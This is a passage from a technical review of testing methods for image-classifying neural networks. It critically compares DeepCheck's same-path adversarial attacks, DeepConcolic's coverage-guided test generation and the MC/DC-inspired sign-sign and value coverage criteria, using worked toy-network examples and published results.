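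The count of 126 attackable pixels is therefore a minimum. Gopinath and colleagues found one attackable pixel each in the images of the 3 and the 6 and describe the network as mostly robust on them, but other pixels in those images may change the label on other paths.

How much a same-path proof covers depends on the size of the activation region. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) shows that some regions are large enough to contain pairs of images that look quite different. Even a large region can contain no change of label, though. *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks* (2018) solves for the smallest label-changing perturbation inside one region at a time, and notes that no solution exists in a region the decision boundary doesn't cross. In that method, a failure in one region is a reason to try another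 and isn't evidence of robustness in general.

A stronger proof has to cover every activation pattern an allowed change could produce. The solver behind *Reluplex* (2017) does this for small neighbourhoods of an input, so if it finds no solution, the neighbourhood contains no adversarial example. Gopinath and colleagues suggest Reluplex as an alternative to Z3, but swapping the solver wouldn't widen the guarantee, because the path condition would still limit it. They also warn that overflow can make linear programming solvers give unsound results when no solution exists, which matters if the result is meant to be a proof.

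Later tools prove what DeepCheck's wording suggests, that no change to any t pixels alters the label. The number of pixel sets is the main obstacle. Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs*, put it at 1.6 × 10¹⁰ for four pixels of an MNIST image. Their tool, CoVerD, and its predecessor, Calzone, need fewer checks because they test larger sets. For example, if no change to a set of 40 pixels can alter the label, then no change to any four of them can either. A fast approximate method handles most sets. When it fails, the tool splits the set into smaller ones, and it uses an exact solver on sets of t pixels.

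*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach by splitting the problem in a way that also fixes changed pixels one by one. One test network, a fully connected MNIST classifier with 1,000 neurons, labelled 99 of 100 test images correctly. An attack program found changes of three pixels or fewer that fooled it on eight of the 99, and FocusBranch proved that no such change exists for the other 91. For changes of up to six pixels, it could prove this for only 13 of the 59 remaining candidates. DeepCheck found a one-pixel attack on every image it tried, but its 92%-accurate network seems to have been unusually easy to fool, and other MNIST classifiers may not fail as often.

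### Same-path attacks compared with other methods

Gopinath and colleagues compare DeepCheck with one other attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which shifts many pixels at once in the direction that most increases the network's error. On the image of the 3, FGSM had to alter almost every pixel along the digit's shape, while DeepCheck altered one.

This comparison is weak evidence about which method is better. FGSM keeps each pixel's change small but doesn't limit the number of pixels changed, so it will lose a comparison based on that number. DeepCheck would probably lose a comparison based on the largest change to any pixel, because it turned a pixel on the digit completely black. The one-pixel attack that Su and colleagues published in 2017 would have been a better match for DeepCheck. The conference paper cites that attack but doesn't run it.

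In the comparison, the FGSM image followed a very different path through the network from the original. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) likewise found that images and their FGSM versions lie in different linear regions, and that the FGSM direction crosses significantly more regions than a random direction does. DeepCheck's search and FGSM therefore tend to find different failures. Gopinath and colleagues suggest retraining a network on more inputs that follow the attacked path, but they didn't test whether that repairs it.

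They also argue that earlier testing tools missed same-path attacks because those tools generated inputs to switch on new neurons. The argument holds for neuron coverage, which counts the hidden neurons that at least one test has switched on. In the toy network, (0, 1) and (0.3, 1) switch on the same neurons, so a tool that already has the first input gains no coverage from the second, even though the label changes. Stricter coverage of this kind wouldn't help, because a test suite with one input for every activation pattern would have complete path coverage and could still miss (0.3, 1).

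Some coverage criteria do require a change of value on an unchanged activation pattern. In *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, Sun and colleagues define value-value coverage, which needs two inputs between which a chosen neuron's value changes by a large amount, while that neuron and every neuron in the previous layer stay in the same state. In their example, which uses the same toy weights, the first layer keeps its pattern between (0, 1) and (0.1, 0.5) and B3 stays on, but B3's value falls from 8 to 2.7. This criterion requires a large change inside the network, whereas DeepCheck searches directly for a different label. Gopinath and colleagues show that same-path attacks exist, but they didn't run a coverage-guided tool on their network to measure how many it would miss.

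## DeepConcolic: generating tests to switch on every neuron

Unlike DeepCheck, DeepConcolic works through a list of internal behaviours to trigger. The simplest list consists of switching on each hidden neuron.

Software testers often measure how much of a program's code a test suite runs, but that measure is useless for a neural network because nearly every input runs all the code. In *DeepXplore*, which describes an earlier tool, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found that for most of the networks they tested, one random input reached 100% code coverage while activating fewer than 10% of the neurons. They proposed neuron coverage instead, the share of neurons that at least one test pushes above a chosen threshold. Sun and colleagues use the simplest version for DeepConcolic, in which a test covers a neuron by switching it on.

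### Coverage requirements as formulas

DeepConcolic expresses each behaviour on its list as a formula about u, a neuron's weighted sum, and v, its output after the ReLU. A formula can add and subtract these quantities, multiply them by constants, compare the result with zero, and combine or count such comparisons. Each formula begins with "there is an input x such that" (written ∃x) or "there are two inputs such that". The formula language also includes "for all inputs", but the coverage criteria don't require it.

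A neuron is on exactly when u and v are equal, so the neuron coverage requirement for B2 in the toy network is

∃x. u[x] − v[x] = 0, where u and v belong to B2.

Neuron boundary coverage asks for unusually high and unusually low values. Each neuron has an upper bound h and a lower bound l, and contributes two requirements:

- ∃x. u[x] − h > 0
- ∃x. u[x] − l < 0

Ma and colleagues proposed this criterion in 2018 with a tool called DeepGauge. They took the bounds from the values each neuron reaches on the training data, so a test that meets either requirement pushes a neuron outside the range seen in training.

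Coverage is the percentage of requirements that the test suite meets. With ReLUs on both hidden layers, the toy network has six requirements for neuron coverage and twelve for neuron boundary coverage. The input (0, 1) switches on A1, A3, B1 and B3, so a suite containing only that input has neuron coverage of 4/6, or 67%.

Checking whether a given suite meets a requirement is quick, but deciding whether any suite could meet it is NP-complete, meaning no known algorithm is fast in every case. DeepConcolic therefore can't guarantee full coverage, or even determine how much coverage is possible.

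### The loop

The algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Run the network on the tests in the suite and cross off the requirements they meet.
2. From the remaining requirements, pick the pair of test and requirement that is closest to success.
3. Solve for a new input near that test that meets the requirement.
4. Check that the new input lies within the distance b of some correctly classified input. If it does, add it to the suite and return to step 1. If not, return to step 2. Once the attempts exceed a set cost, record the requirement as failed.

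The loop ends when the suite has met every requirement or the tool has stopped trying to meet the remaining ones. DeepConcolic then runs its robustness oracle on the finished suite.

Steps 1 and 2 are the concrete half of concolic testing, and step 3 is the symbolic half. The published pseudocode has a gap at step 4. A failed attempt leaves the suite and the requirements unchanged, so step 2 would pick the same pair again. An implementation needs a rule for moving on to the next pair.

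The oracle does not affect which inputs the loop generates. Sun and colleagues present this as an advantage because it matches how testers of ordinary software work and lets the same loop be used for any criterion that the formulas can express. It also means that the loop does not search for inputs that change the label, so any adversarial examples are by-products of the search for coverage.

### Choosing what to aim for

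For neuron coverage, the neuron "closest to success" is the one whose negative sum is nearest zero. One ordinary run per test gives every neuron's sum, so the ranking takes little computation.

Raw sums aren't comparable between layers, because values in one layer may be many times larger than those in another. Sun and colleagues give the example of a layer whose lowest value is −10, followed by one whose lowest value is −100. A neuron at −2 in the second layer is then arguably closer to switching on than a neuron at −1 in the first. DeepConcolic therefore multiplies each sum by a constant for its layer, estimated from a large sample of inputs so that average values in all layers have a similar size.

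In the toy network, A2 and B2 are both at −2 for the input (0, 1). The sums at that input have an average size of 4/3 in the first layer and 13/3 in the second. If we scale by these averages, A2 is at −1.5 and B2 at about −0.46, so the tool would aim for B2. (The real tool would use many inputs to set the scale.)

B2 is the better choice here, but scaling by layer doesn't always find the easier target, because a neuron's sum alone doesn't determine how far the input has to move. On this path, B2's sum is 17x₁ − 2x₂, which can rise by 19 for each unit of L∞ change, while A2's sum is −2x₂, which can rise by only 2. Switching on B2 therefore takes a change of 2/19, compared with 1 for A2. Dividing each sum by the total absolute value of its coefficients would rank neurons by roughly the distance the input must move, and DeepCheck's arrays already contain those coefficients. Sun and colleagues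 acknowledge that other heuristics are possible and say theirs worked well in their experiments.

### Solving for the new input

Step 3 mainly uses a linear program. Given a test t and a neuron to switch on, the program finds the input closest to t that reverses the target neuron's state while keeping every neuron in the earlier layers in the state it had for t. It ignores the other neurons in the target's layer and all later layers, because they can't affect the target.

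For B2 and the input (0, 1), the program is:

```
minimise d, where
  -d <= x1 - 0 <= d        distance from (0, 1)
  -d <= x2 - 1 <= d
  4*x1 + x2     >= 0       A1 stays on
  -2*x2         <  0       A2 stays off
  -x1 + x2      >= 0       A3 stays on
  17*x1 - 2*x2  >= 0       B2 switches on
```

B2's sum starts at −2. Raising x₁ by d adds 17d to it and lowering x₂ by d adds 2d, so the sum reaches zero when 19d = 2. The nearest solution is (2/19, 17/19), about (0.105, 0.895), at an L∞ distance of 2/19. There, the sums for A1, A2 and A3 are 25/19, −34/19 and 15/19, so all three keep their states. Changing x₁ alone would take a slightly larger step of 2/17.

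An ordinary concolic step would also have kept the condition for B1, because B1 comes before B2 in the translated program. DeepConcolic drops it, so the solver has fewer constraints to satisfy.

The tool's constraints give each neuron its own variables for u and v, with equations linking them to the previous layer, instead of using ready-made expressions such as 17x₁ − 2x₂. The two forms have the same solutions. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* attributes this encoding to a follow-up to DeepConcolic, but the DeepConcolic paper already contains it and credits it to *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, from earlier in 2018.

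The new test raises the toy network's neuron coverage from 4/6 to 5/6. If B1 and B3 are again the scores for labels 1 and 2, they are now about 3.4 and 5.8, so the network still outputs label 2. The new input is 0.105 from (0, 1), within the bound of 0.3, and it passes the oracle.

This test only just switches B2 on. Its sum is exactly zero, which DeepConcolic counts as on, but B2 still outputs zero. Minimising the distance tends to have this effect, because the solver stops as soon as it meets the requirement. The test then counts towards coverage while the rest of the network behaves almost as it did before. To address this, the tool later added a minimum distance, which it draws at random for each linear program, by default between 1/255 and about 0.1 for images (Berthier, Sun and colleagues, *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks*, 2021).

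For neuron boundary coverage, the program keeps the whole activation pattern and requires the target neuron's sum to pass its bound. Suppose B3's highest value on the training data is 9. For the input (0, 1), B3 is 8, and its sum on that path is −13x₁ + 8x₂. If inputs can't exceed 1, x₂ can't increase, but lowering x₁ to just below −1/13 raises B3 above 9 without changing any neuron's state. Like DeepCheck, DeepConcolic stays on one path in this case, but it looks for an extreme value inside the network instead of a new label.

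### When the linear program has no solution

As with DeepCheck, a failure to find a solution applies to only one activation pattern, here the pattern of the layers before the target neuron.

For the starting input (0, −1), Sun and colleagues report in *Testing Deep Neural Networks* that A2 is on, A1 and A3 are off, and B1 is at −14. On this path B1's sum is 14x₂, so switching B1 on requires x₂ to be at least 0, while keeping A2 on requires x₂ to be at most 0. So x₂ must be 0. Keeping A1 off then requires x₁ to be negative, but keeping A3 off requires it to be positive. The program therefore has no solution, even though the input (0, 1) switches B1 on with a value of 3.

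DeepConcolic doesn't try to rule out the other patterns. It may reach the neuron later from another test in its growing suite, so the starting inputs can affect the final coverage.

The validity check can also reject every test for a neuron that is easy to switch on. After the step above, A2 is the only neuron in the toy network that no test has switched on. It is in the first hidden layer, so no earlier neuron constrains it, and the program only has to lower x₂ to 0. But any such input is at least 1 away from (0, 1). If (0, 1) is the only labelled input and b is 0.3, DeepConcolic rejects every solution and records A2 as failed. A labelled input close to x₂ = 0 would make the same test valid.

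A final coverage of 83% could therefore mean that the remaining neurons can never switch on, that they switch on only for inputs far from the labelled data, or that the search ran out of time.

### Engines that don't use a path condition

The L₀ distance is the number of changed pixels, which isn't a linear function of the pixel values, so linear programs can't minimise it. DeepConcolic instead uses a global optimisation method that some of its developers had designed for measuring robustness. The method searches for an input that switches the target neuron on, changing as few pixels as it can. Berthier and colleagues call it pixelwise optimisation.

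A third engine handles Lipschitz constants, which measure how steeply a network's output can change. A constant c holds for a region of inputs if, for every two inputs in the region, the distance between the outputs is at most c times the distance between the inputs. In the toy network, moving from (0, 1) to (0.1, 1) changes the scores from 3 and 8 to 3.7 and 6.7. The largest change in a score is 1.3 for an input change of 0.1, so no constant below 13 can hold there. (The printed definition compares values in the input layer, which would make the ratio 1 for every pair. Sun and colleagues presumably meant the output layer.)

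Each Lipschitz requirement is met by two inputs near a given image that disprove a proposed Lipschitz constant c. The engine finds them with compass search, a method that needs no gradients. It tries a step in each direction, moves if the result improves, and shortens the step if no direction helps. The engine first fixes the original image and looks for the nearby input whose output differs most from the image's. If that pair doesn't disprove c, the engine fixes the new input and looks for a better partner, and so on until it stops making progress.

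Sun and colleagues tested compass search on 50 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They tried values of c from 0.01 to 20 in steps of 0.01, and compared the search with up to a million random pairs of inputs. For one MNIST image, the random pairs disproved values of c only up to 3.23, while compass search disproved values up to 10.38. Compass search also did better than random pairs across the other images in both collections.

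Random pairs are an easy baseline to beat because, as Sun and colleagues point out, most pairs of images in such a high-dimensional space give small ratios, typically between 1 and 2. A gradient-based search would have been a harder comparison, since the gradient measures local steepness directly, but they didn't run one. Also, 10.38 is a lower bound on the network's true constant near that image.

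It's debatable whether these two engines are symbolic. Sun and colleagues count optimisation as symbolic analysis because, like constraint solving, it "work[s] with a set of test cases in a single run", but many ordinary search methods would also qualify by that standard. The linear program reasons about all the inputs on a path at once, as symbolic execution does, so its failure proves something about a whole activation pattern. Compass search only evaluates the network at one point at a time, so its failure to find a pair proves nothing. The Lipschitz results, and probably the L₀ results, are therefore better evidence for guided search than for symbolic execution.

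### Coverage compared with DeepXplore

Sun and colleagues compared DeepConcolic with DeepXplore, which uses several networks trained for the same task. DeepXplore changes an input by following gradients, aiming to make the networks disagree and switch on new neurons at the same time. It allows only changes that resemble real conditions, such as different lighting or a covered patch.

Both tools started from one randomly chosen image. DeepConcolic could run for up to 12 hours, and the coverage figures are averages over at least ten runs.

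| Neuron coverage | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepConcolic, L∞ | 97.60% | 84.98% |
| DeepConcolic, L₀ | 95.91% | 98.63% |
| DeepXplore, lighting | 80.77% | 77.56% |
| DeepXplore, occlusion | 82.68% | 81.48% |
| DeepXplore, blackout | 81.61% | 83.25% |

DeepConcolic reached higher coverage in every case, although on CIFAR-10 its L∞ result was less than two points above DeepXplore's best. DeepXplore finished in seconds, and the experiment doesn't show what coverage it would have reached with the same time as DeepConcolic and more starting images, which is how people would normally use it. DeepConcolic could also choose inputs more freely, because they only had to stay within a certain distance of labelled data.

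Sample runs from 2021 give an idea of how coverage builds up. Berthier and colleagues tested a small convolutional network for Fashion-MNIST, a collection of greyscale images of clothing:

| Engine | Layers counted | Coverage at the start | Coverage at the end | Tests generated | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixelwise (L₀), 100 iterations | all three ReLU layers | 36.5% | 56.9% | 92 | 4 |
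| Linear program (L∞), 10 iterations | first ReLU layer | 37.5% | 37.8% | 10 | 0 |

A single image of clothing switches on over a third of the neurons. We calculate from the layer sizes that the pixelwise tests then added about 5,500 neurons, or 60 per test, while the linear program's ten tests added 75 in total. These short demonstration runs aren't a controlled comparison, because the engines covered different layers, but they do show that one test often switches on many neurons besides its target.

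### How many tests were adversarial

After measuring coverage, Sun and colleagues also reported how many of the generated tests failed the robustness oracle. They used the two criteria above and sign-sign coverage, which concerns pairs of neurons in adjacent layers. The table gives the share of tests that were adversarial and, in brackets, the smallest distance at which one occurred.

| Criterion | MNIST, L∞ | CIFAR-10, L∞ | MNIST, L₀ | CIFAR-10, L₀ |
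|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 13.93% (0.0039) | 0.79% (0.0039) | 0.53% (1 pixel) | 5.59% (1 pixel) |
| Sign-sign coverage | 0.02% (0.1215) | 0.36% (0.0039) | not reported | not reported |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 0.20% (0.0806) | 7.71% (0.0113) | 0.09% (1 pixel) | 4.13% (1 pixel) |

The share of generated tests that are adversarial examples ranges from about one in seven to one in 5,000, and no criterion or distance is consistently best. With neuron coverage, the L∞ search produced adversarial examples 26 times as often as the L₀ search on MNIST, but only a seventh as often on CIFAR-10. Sun and colleagues conclude that researchers should examine coverage criteria with several distance measures.

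The rows are hard to compare because neuron coverage started from a single image, while the other two criteria started from 1,000 images and covered only a subset of the neurons. Sun and colleagues don't report how often random changes of the same size fool these networks, so we can't tell how much the search for coverage contributed. The shares may be low partly because the linear program tends to stop as soon as the target neuron switches on, which leaves most tests very similar to the inputs they came from.

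The smallest distances describe only the closest cases in each suite. The L∞ figure of 0.0039 is 1/255, the smallest possible step in a pixel's brightness, and the L₀ searches found examples that differ in one pixel. These cases show that some images lie almost on the boundary between two labels, which isn't surprising for networks of this kind.

A year later, Sun, Huang and colleagues presented the released tool in *DeepConcolic* (2019) as rigorous enough for testing networks in safety-related applications. The 2018 experiments give this claim little support. They cover two small image collections, and neuron boundary coverage stayed low, as Sun and colleagues acknowledged at the time. In 2021, Berthier and colleagues wrote more modestly that most of their tools, which include DeepConcolic, were originally meant to support academic experiments.

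### An independent rerun

*Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2021) ran DeepConcolic again with its global optimisation engine and the same 12-hour limit. It compared DeepConcolic with DeepXplore and DLFuzz, another gradient-based tool, which needs only one network. It counted a neuron as covered only if its output exceeded 0.25, a threshold common in the DeepXplore and DLFuzz experiments.

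| MNIST network | DeepConcolic | DeepXplore | DLFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 55.8% | 55.8% | 50.0% |
| LeNet-4 | 58.1% | 75.0% | 71.6% |
| LeNet-5 | 64.6% | 79.1% | 78.0% |
| Network from the DeepConcolic paper | 63.1% | 73.3% | 71.7% |

DeepConcolic no longer has the lead it had in 2018, even on the network design from its own paper. On four networks that read house numbers in photographs, the three tools scored within four points of each other.

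The set-up probably explains much of the reversal. DeepXplore and DLFuzz each started from 500 images, while DeepConcolic started from one. The 0.25 threshold also puts DeepConcolic at a disadvantage, because its search aims only to bring a neuron above zero. The tools may have counted neurons differently too. Dola and colleagues list 52 neurons for LeNet-1, which is possible only if each convolutional filter counts as one neuron, however many positions in the image it covers. In DeepConcolic's 2021 logs, each position is a separate target. A neuron coverage figure therefore means little without the threshold, the starting inputs and the counting rule.

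Dola and colleagues also tested whether the generated images resembled the training data. They trained a variational autoencoder, a network that can estimate how probable an input is given its training data. They set the cut-off to separate MNIST digits from images of clothing, with an error rate below 2% in each direction. The check classified every DeepConcolic test on all eight networks as invalid. DeepXplore's results depended on the type of change. On the MNIST networks, over 90% of its occlusion tests were invalid, but under 1% of its blackout tests were.

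The digits may still have been readable, since a few bright pixels in a corner where training images are always black could make an image very improbable. But the result does show that being close to a labelled image, which is all DeepConcolic's own check requires, is a much weaker condition than resembling the training data. The 2021 version has an optional filter that compares each new input with its nearest neighbours in the data and rejects outliers, although Berthier and colleagues suggest it mainly for inputs other than images.

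## Tests modelled on the avionics criterion MC/DC

Neuron coverage treats each neuron separately. In the toy network, the inputs (0, 1) and (0.1, −0.1) together switch on all six hidden neurons, giving 100% neuron coverage. But they don't isolate the effect of any first-layer neuron on the second layer, because A2 and A3 change state at the same time. In 2018, Sun and colleagues proposed four stricter criteria for pairs of neurons in adjacent layers. They adapted the criteria from modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which aviation authorities require for the most critical flight software.

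### MC/DC in ordinary software

A decision is a true-or-false expression in a program, and its conditions are the simple comparisons inside it. MC/DC requires the tests to make every condition and every decision come out both true and false. The tests must also show that changing each condition alone can change the decision's outcome.

DO-178C, the main document that authorities use to approve airborne software, requires MC/DC only for Level A, the software that an aircraft needs to keep flying and land safely. The rule comes from DO-178C's predecessor, DO-178B. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) explain in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* that aviation relies on measures of this kind because nobody has found an objective measure of software quality, the statistical methods that work for physical devices don't apply to software, and testers can't try every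 input.

Sun and colleagues illustrate MC/DC with the decision

((a > 3) or (b = 0)) and (c ≠ 4)

and four tests:

| Test | a > 3 | b = 0 | c ≠ 4 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | true | false | false |
| 2 | true | false | true | true |
| 3 | false | false | true | false |
| 4 | false | true | true | true |

Tests 1 and 2 alone make each condition and the decision both true and false. But all three conditions change between these tests, so the pair can't show which one changed the decision. Tests 2 and 3 differ only in a > 3, tests 3 and 4 only in b = 0, and tests 1 and 4 only in c ≠ 4. The decision changes in each of these pairs, so the four tests achieve full MC/DC without trying all eight combinations.

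Suppose the decision should depend only on a and c, and the programmer included b = 0 by mistake. The program still passes tests 1 and 2, but it fails test 4, where the right answer is false. MC/DC was bound to expose this mistake because it requires two tests in which changing only whether b = 0 changes the program's answer. The right answer is the same for both tests, so the program must fail one of them.

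MC/DC works in aviation because someone knows the right answer for each test. Engineers write their tests from the software's requirements and then measure MC/DC to find what the tests missed.

### From conditions to neurons

Sun and colleagues treat each neuron as a decision and the neurons in the previous layer as its conditions. They reason that neurons in deeper layers respond to more complex features of the input, so tests should check how simpler features affect more complex ones.

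A Boolean condition can change only between true and false. A neuron can switch on or off, which they call a sign change, or it can keep its state while its value changes. The tester decides how large a value change has to be, for instance a doubling. This gives four criteria, each named after the change in the condition neuron and then the change in the decision neuron. Each needs two tests, between which the following happens:

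| Criterion | Condition neuron | Other neurons in its layer | Decision neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign (SSC) | switches | keep their states | switches |
| Value-sign | keeps its state, value changes | keep their states | switches |
| Sign-value | switches | keep their states | keeps its state, value changes |
| Value-value | keeps its state, value changes | keep their states | keeps its state, value changes |

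SSC is the closest to MC/DC, and the other three criteria cover effects that it misses. For example, value-sign coverage covers the case in the toy network where x₁ rises from 0 to 0.8 with x₂ at 1. No first-layer neuron switches on or off, but B3 falls from 8 to −2.4 and switches off.

The definitions also allow a set of neurons in place of a single one. A set switches only when every neuron in it switches.

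### Checking one pair by hand

Sun and colleagues use the inputs (0.1, 0) and (0, −1) to show SSC on the toy network:

| Neuron | Sum at (0.1, 0) | Sum at (0, −1) | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.4 | −1 | switches off |
| A2 | 0 | 2 | stays on |
| A3 | −0.1 | −1 | stays off |
| B1 | 0.8 | −14 | switches off |
| B2 | 1.2 | 12 | stays on |
| B3 | −0.4 | 8 | switches on |

A1 is the only first-layer neuron that switches, and B1 switches too, so these two tests cover the pair (A1, B1). They also cover (A1, B3). B2 stays on but its value grows tenfold, so the tests cover (A1, B2) under sign-value coverage if the tester counts that as a large change.

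The result depends on counting A2 as on when its sum is exactly zero. If zero counted as off, as in DeepCheck, A2 would also switch and the tests would cover nothing under SSC. Replacing (0.1, 0) with (0.1, −0.01) avoids the problem, because A2's sum is then 0.02.

A more serious problem is that A1 causes very little of the change in B1. B1's sum falls by 14.8. Switching A1 off accounts for 0.8 of this, and the other 14 comes from A2, which has a weight of −7 and rises from 0 to 2. In a Boolean decision, holding the other conditions fixed isolates the effect of the one that changes. Keeping the other neurons' on/off states fixed doesn't do this, because a neuron's value can change a lot while it stays on. Sun and colleagues describe SSC as evidence that the condition neuron "independently affects" the decision neuron, but it doesn't establish that.

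### Between neuron coverage and path coverage

Sun and colleagues call one criterion weaker than another if every test suite that satisfies the second also satisfies the first. Neuron coverage is weaker than SSC because a neuron that switches between two tests must be on in one of them. SSC is weaker than path coverage, which requires a test for every activation pattern, because whether two tests cover a pair under SSC depends only on their patterns. A suite with every pattern therefore covers every pair that any suite could.

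If we leave out the all-zero input, where every sum is exactly zero, the smallest complete test suite for the toy network has two tests for neuron coverage, eight for SSC and twelve for path coverage. The two tests at the start of this section achieve full neuron coverage but cover none of the nine SSC pairs.

The ordering applies only to complete suites, so it can't be used to compare a suite that reaches 90% on one criterion with a suite that reaches 60% on another. Path coverage also doesn't guarantee that a suite meets the three criteria that involve values, since a single test per pattern may miss a large change of value within that pattern.

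SSC also creates many more targets than neuron coverage. The largest network in the experiments below has 378 hidden neurons, which form 22,852 pairs in adjacent hidden layers.

### Ten networks tested with linear programs

In the 2019 paper, Sun and colleagues trained ten fully connected networks on MNIST, each with three to five hidden layers and an accuracy of at least 97%. They generated the tests with DeepConcolic's linear program, adding constraints that make the condition neuron and the decision neuron change as the criterion requires.

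| Criterion | Coverage | Adversarial share of tests | Average adversarial share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign | 86.7–100% | 5.8–18.9% | 9.8% |
| Value-sign | 99.1–100% | 5.0–15.8% | 8.3% |
| Sign-value | 98.3–100% | 2.4–6.7% | 4.2% |
| Value-value | 93.9–100% | 4.5–21.1% | 10.2% |

The value-sign figures are less impressive than they look because Sun and colleagues, to speed up the experiments, didn't specify how much the condition neuron's value had to change. As a result, any two tests that switch a decision neuron while every neuron in the previous layer keeps its state cover that decision neuron with all of its conditions. The same shortcut applies to value-value coverage.

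SSC was the hardest criterion to complete. The three networks below 90% coverage all have five hidden layers, and a breakdown by layer for three of the networks suggests that deeper pairs are harder to cover. Sun and colleagues recommend using more starting images in such cases. The toy network shows why this can help. Starting from (0, 1), no linear program can cover (A1, B2), because B2 is off there and stays off when A1 switches off. From (0.3, 1), where B2 is on, switching A1 off also switches B2 off. But the nearest input that does this is 0.44 away, beyond the bound of 0.3 used in DeepConcolic's 2018 experiments.

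The same breakdown showed that most adversarial examples came from tests of the middle layers. These figures are shares of all the adversarial examples found and aren't adjusted for the number of tests each layer received. In the largest network, the layers with the most pairs are in the middle or just after it, which may explain part of the pattern there.

Sun and colleagues take the adversarial examples as evidence that the criteria are useful. They point out that a few of their non-adversarial tests are enough for high neuron coverage, so a suite can score well on neuron coverage without exposing any failure. But a milder version of this objection applies to SSC. On average about 90% of the SSC tests weren't adversarial, so a suite of only those tests would probably still cover most pairs.

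The adversarial shares also conflict with the earlier results for DeepConcolic. Using the same distance and the same kind of linear program, Sun and colleagues found in 2018 that only 0.02% of SSC tests on MNIST were adversarial. The lowest share in the 2019 experiment is almost 300 times as high. The two experiments used different networks, and an adversarial share clearly depends on much more than the criterion. The 2019 paper doesn't discuss the discrepancy or include a comparison with random changes.

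Sun and colleagues also suggest using the share of adversarial tests to compare networks. They trained two convolutional networks on the same task, one with 14,208 hidden neurons and one with 1,536. SSC was at least 99.7% for both, but about 1.5% of the tests were adversarial for the large network and about 7% for the small one. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a much simpler attack, ranked the two networks in the same order. This supports the result, but it also means that FGSM alone would have been enough to choose between them.

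### Larger networks, tested by gradient search

Linear programs become too slow for networks with millions of neurons, so for larger networks Sun and colleagues replaced the symbolic engine with a search that follows gradients:

1. Take an image from the data set and use FGSM to make a changed copy.
2. Check whether the image and the copy cover the chosen pair. If they do, stop.
3. If too many other neurons have switched, move the copy back by following the gradient downhill. Otherwise, move it further by following the gradient uphill.
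4. Adjust the step size and return to step 2. After a fixed number of steps, try the next image.

As with compass search, a failure to find a pair proves nothing.

On a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, the gradient-based search reached over 90% SSC, and 84.36% of its tests were adversarial. The symbolic engine produced none of these tests. Most of the adversarial examples could be due to FGSM, the attack that the search starts with, rather than to SSC. FGSM is designed to change the label, and the search follows the gradient of the network's output, not of the two chosen neurons. SSC only determines when the search stops and whether it moves forwards or back. Sun and colleagues didn't report how many adversarial examples FGSM would have found without SSC.

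They also ran the search on VGG16, a large network for classifying the photographs in the ImageNet collection. The condition in each pair was an arbitrary set of neurons, and the decision was a single neuron. They sampled 2,000 pairs for each of three maximum set sizes:

| Maximum size of the set, as a share of its layer | Adversarial share of tests |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.5% |
| 0.5% | 13.6% |
| 1.0% | 14.6% |

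Smaller sets led to adversarial examples that were closer to the original images. This makes sense, since SSC allows nothing outside the set to switch, and small changes to the image switch fewer neurons. Each adversarial example still differed slightly from the original in about half of its pixels. In one, the network labelled a traffic light as a lipstick. Sun and colleagues don't report what share of the 2,000 pairs the search covered, so the experiment shows that the method runs on a network of this size but not how thoroughly it tests the network.

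They also used sign-value coverage on VGG16 to push neurons above the highest values they had reached on the training data. This raised the adversarial share to 22.7%, but the average distance from the original image was 3.49, compared with at most about 0.25 for SSC. With changes that large, the original label may no longer be right, so these examples are much weaker evidence of faults.

*Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) criticises the MC/DC-style criteria for assuming a fully connected feed-forward network, which excludes recurrent networks and networks with attention. The criteria don't require full connectivity, since the CIFAR-10 and VGG16 experiments applied them to networks with convolutional layers. The rest of the criticism seems fair, because the criteria need layers of neurons that affect only the next layer. The sign-based criteria also need neurons to be either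 on or off, while attention weights come from a softmax and are never exactly zero.

### Adding one digit at a time

Adversarial examples test robustness to small changes, but a test suite should also exercise everything the network is supposed to do. Sun and colleagues checked whether coverage reflects this by measuring it on ordinary MNIST images. They treated each label as one function of the network, so images of three of the ten digits should give 30% functional coverage. They started with all the validation images of 0, then added those of 1, and so on up to 9.

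The images of 0 alone gave more than 90% neuron coverage on all ten networks, so neuron coverage can't distinguish a suite that contains one digit from a suite that contains all ten. Coverage also passed 90% immediately under a criterion that divides each neuron's range of values into two halves and requires a test in each. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* also criticizes neuron coverage, citing experiments in which 25 random inputs reached nearly 100%.

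SSC rose roughly linearly as Sun and colleagues added digit images, reaching about 30% or less with all 10,000. It stays low because a pair of ordinary images usually switches many neurons at once and so rarely isolates one. Sun and colleagues conclude that SSC measures how many tests are meaningfully different and is a good proxy for functional coverage.

The experiment doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity, however. Each new digit added about 1,000 images, and SSC compares images in pairs, so the number of pairs grew from about half a million for the images of 0 to about 50 million for the full set. SSC might have risen in much the same way if the extra images had all shown the digit 0.

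Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) ran a fairer test in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* by keeping the number of images fixed. They used sets of 800 MNIST images drawn from one, two, three, five, seven or ten digits. Neuron coverage was 100% for every set, which confirms the earlier finding. SSC and sign-value coverage were 0% for every set, so they couldn't distinguish a set with one digit from a set with ten either. Value-sign and value-value coverage were both highest with all ten digits, which suggests that variety matters for those two metrics.

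This doesn't refute the 2019 result, because Usman and colleagues used far fewer images and applied the criteria to whole feature maps, the groups of neurons that share a convolutional filter. In the same paper, SSC on full standard test sets ranged from 5.8% to 44.2% across five networks. The highest and lowest figures both came from networks tested on the same 10,000 MNIST images, so no SSC percentage can serve as a general standard for a good test set.

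## DeepConcolic on learned features and on a vehicle tracker

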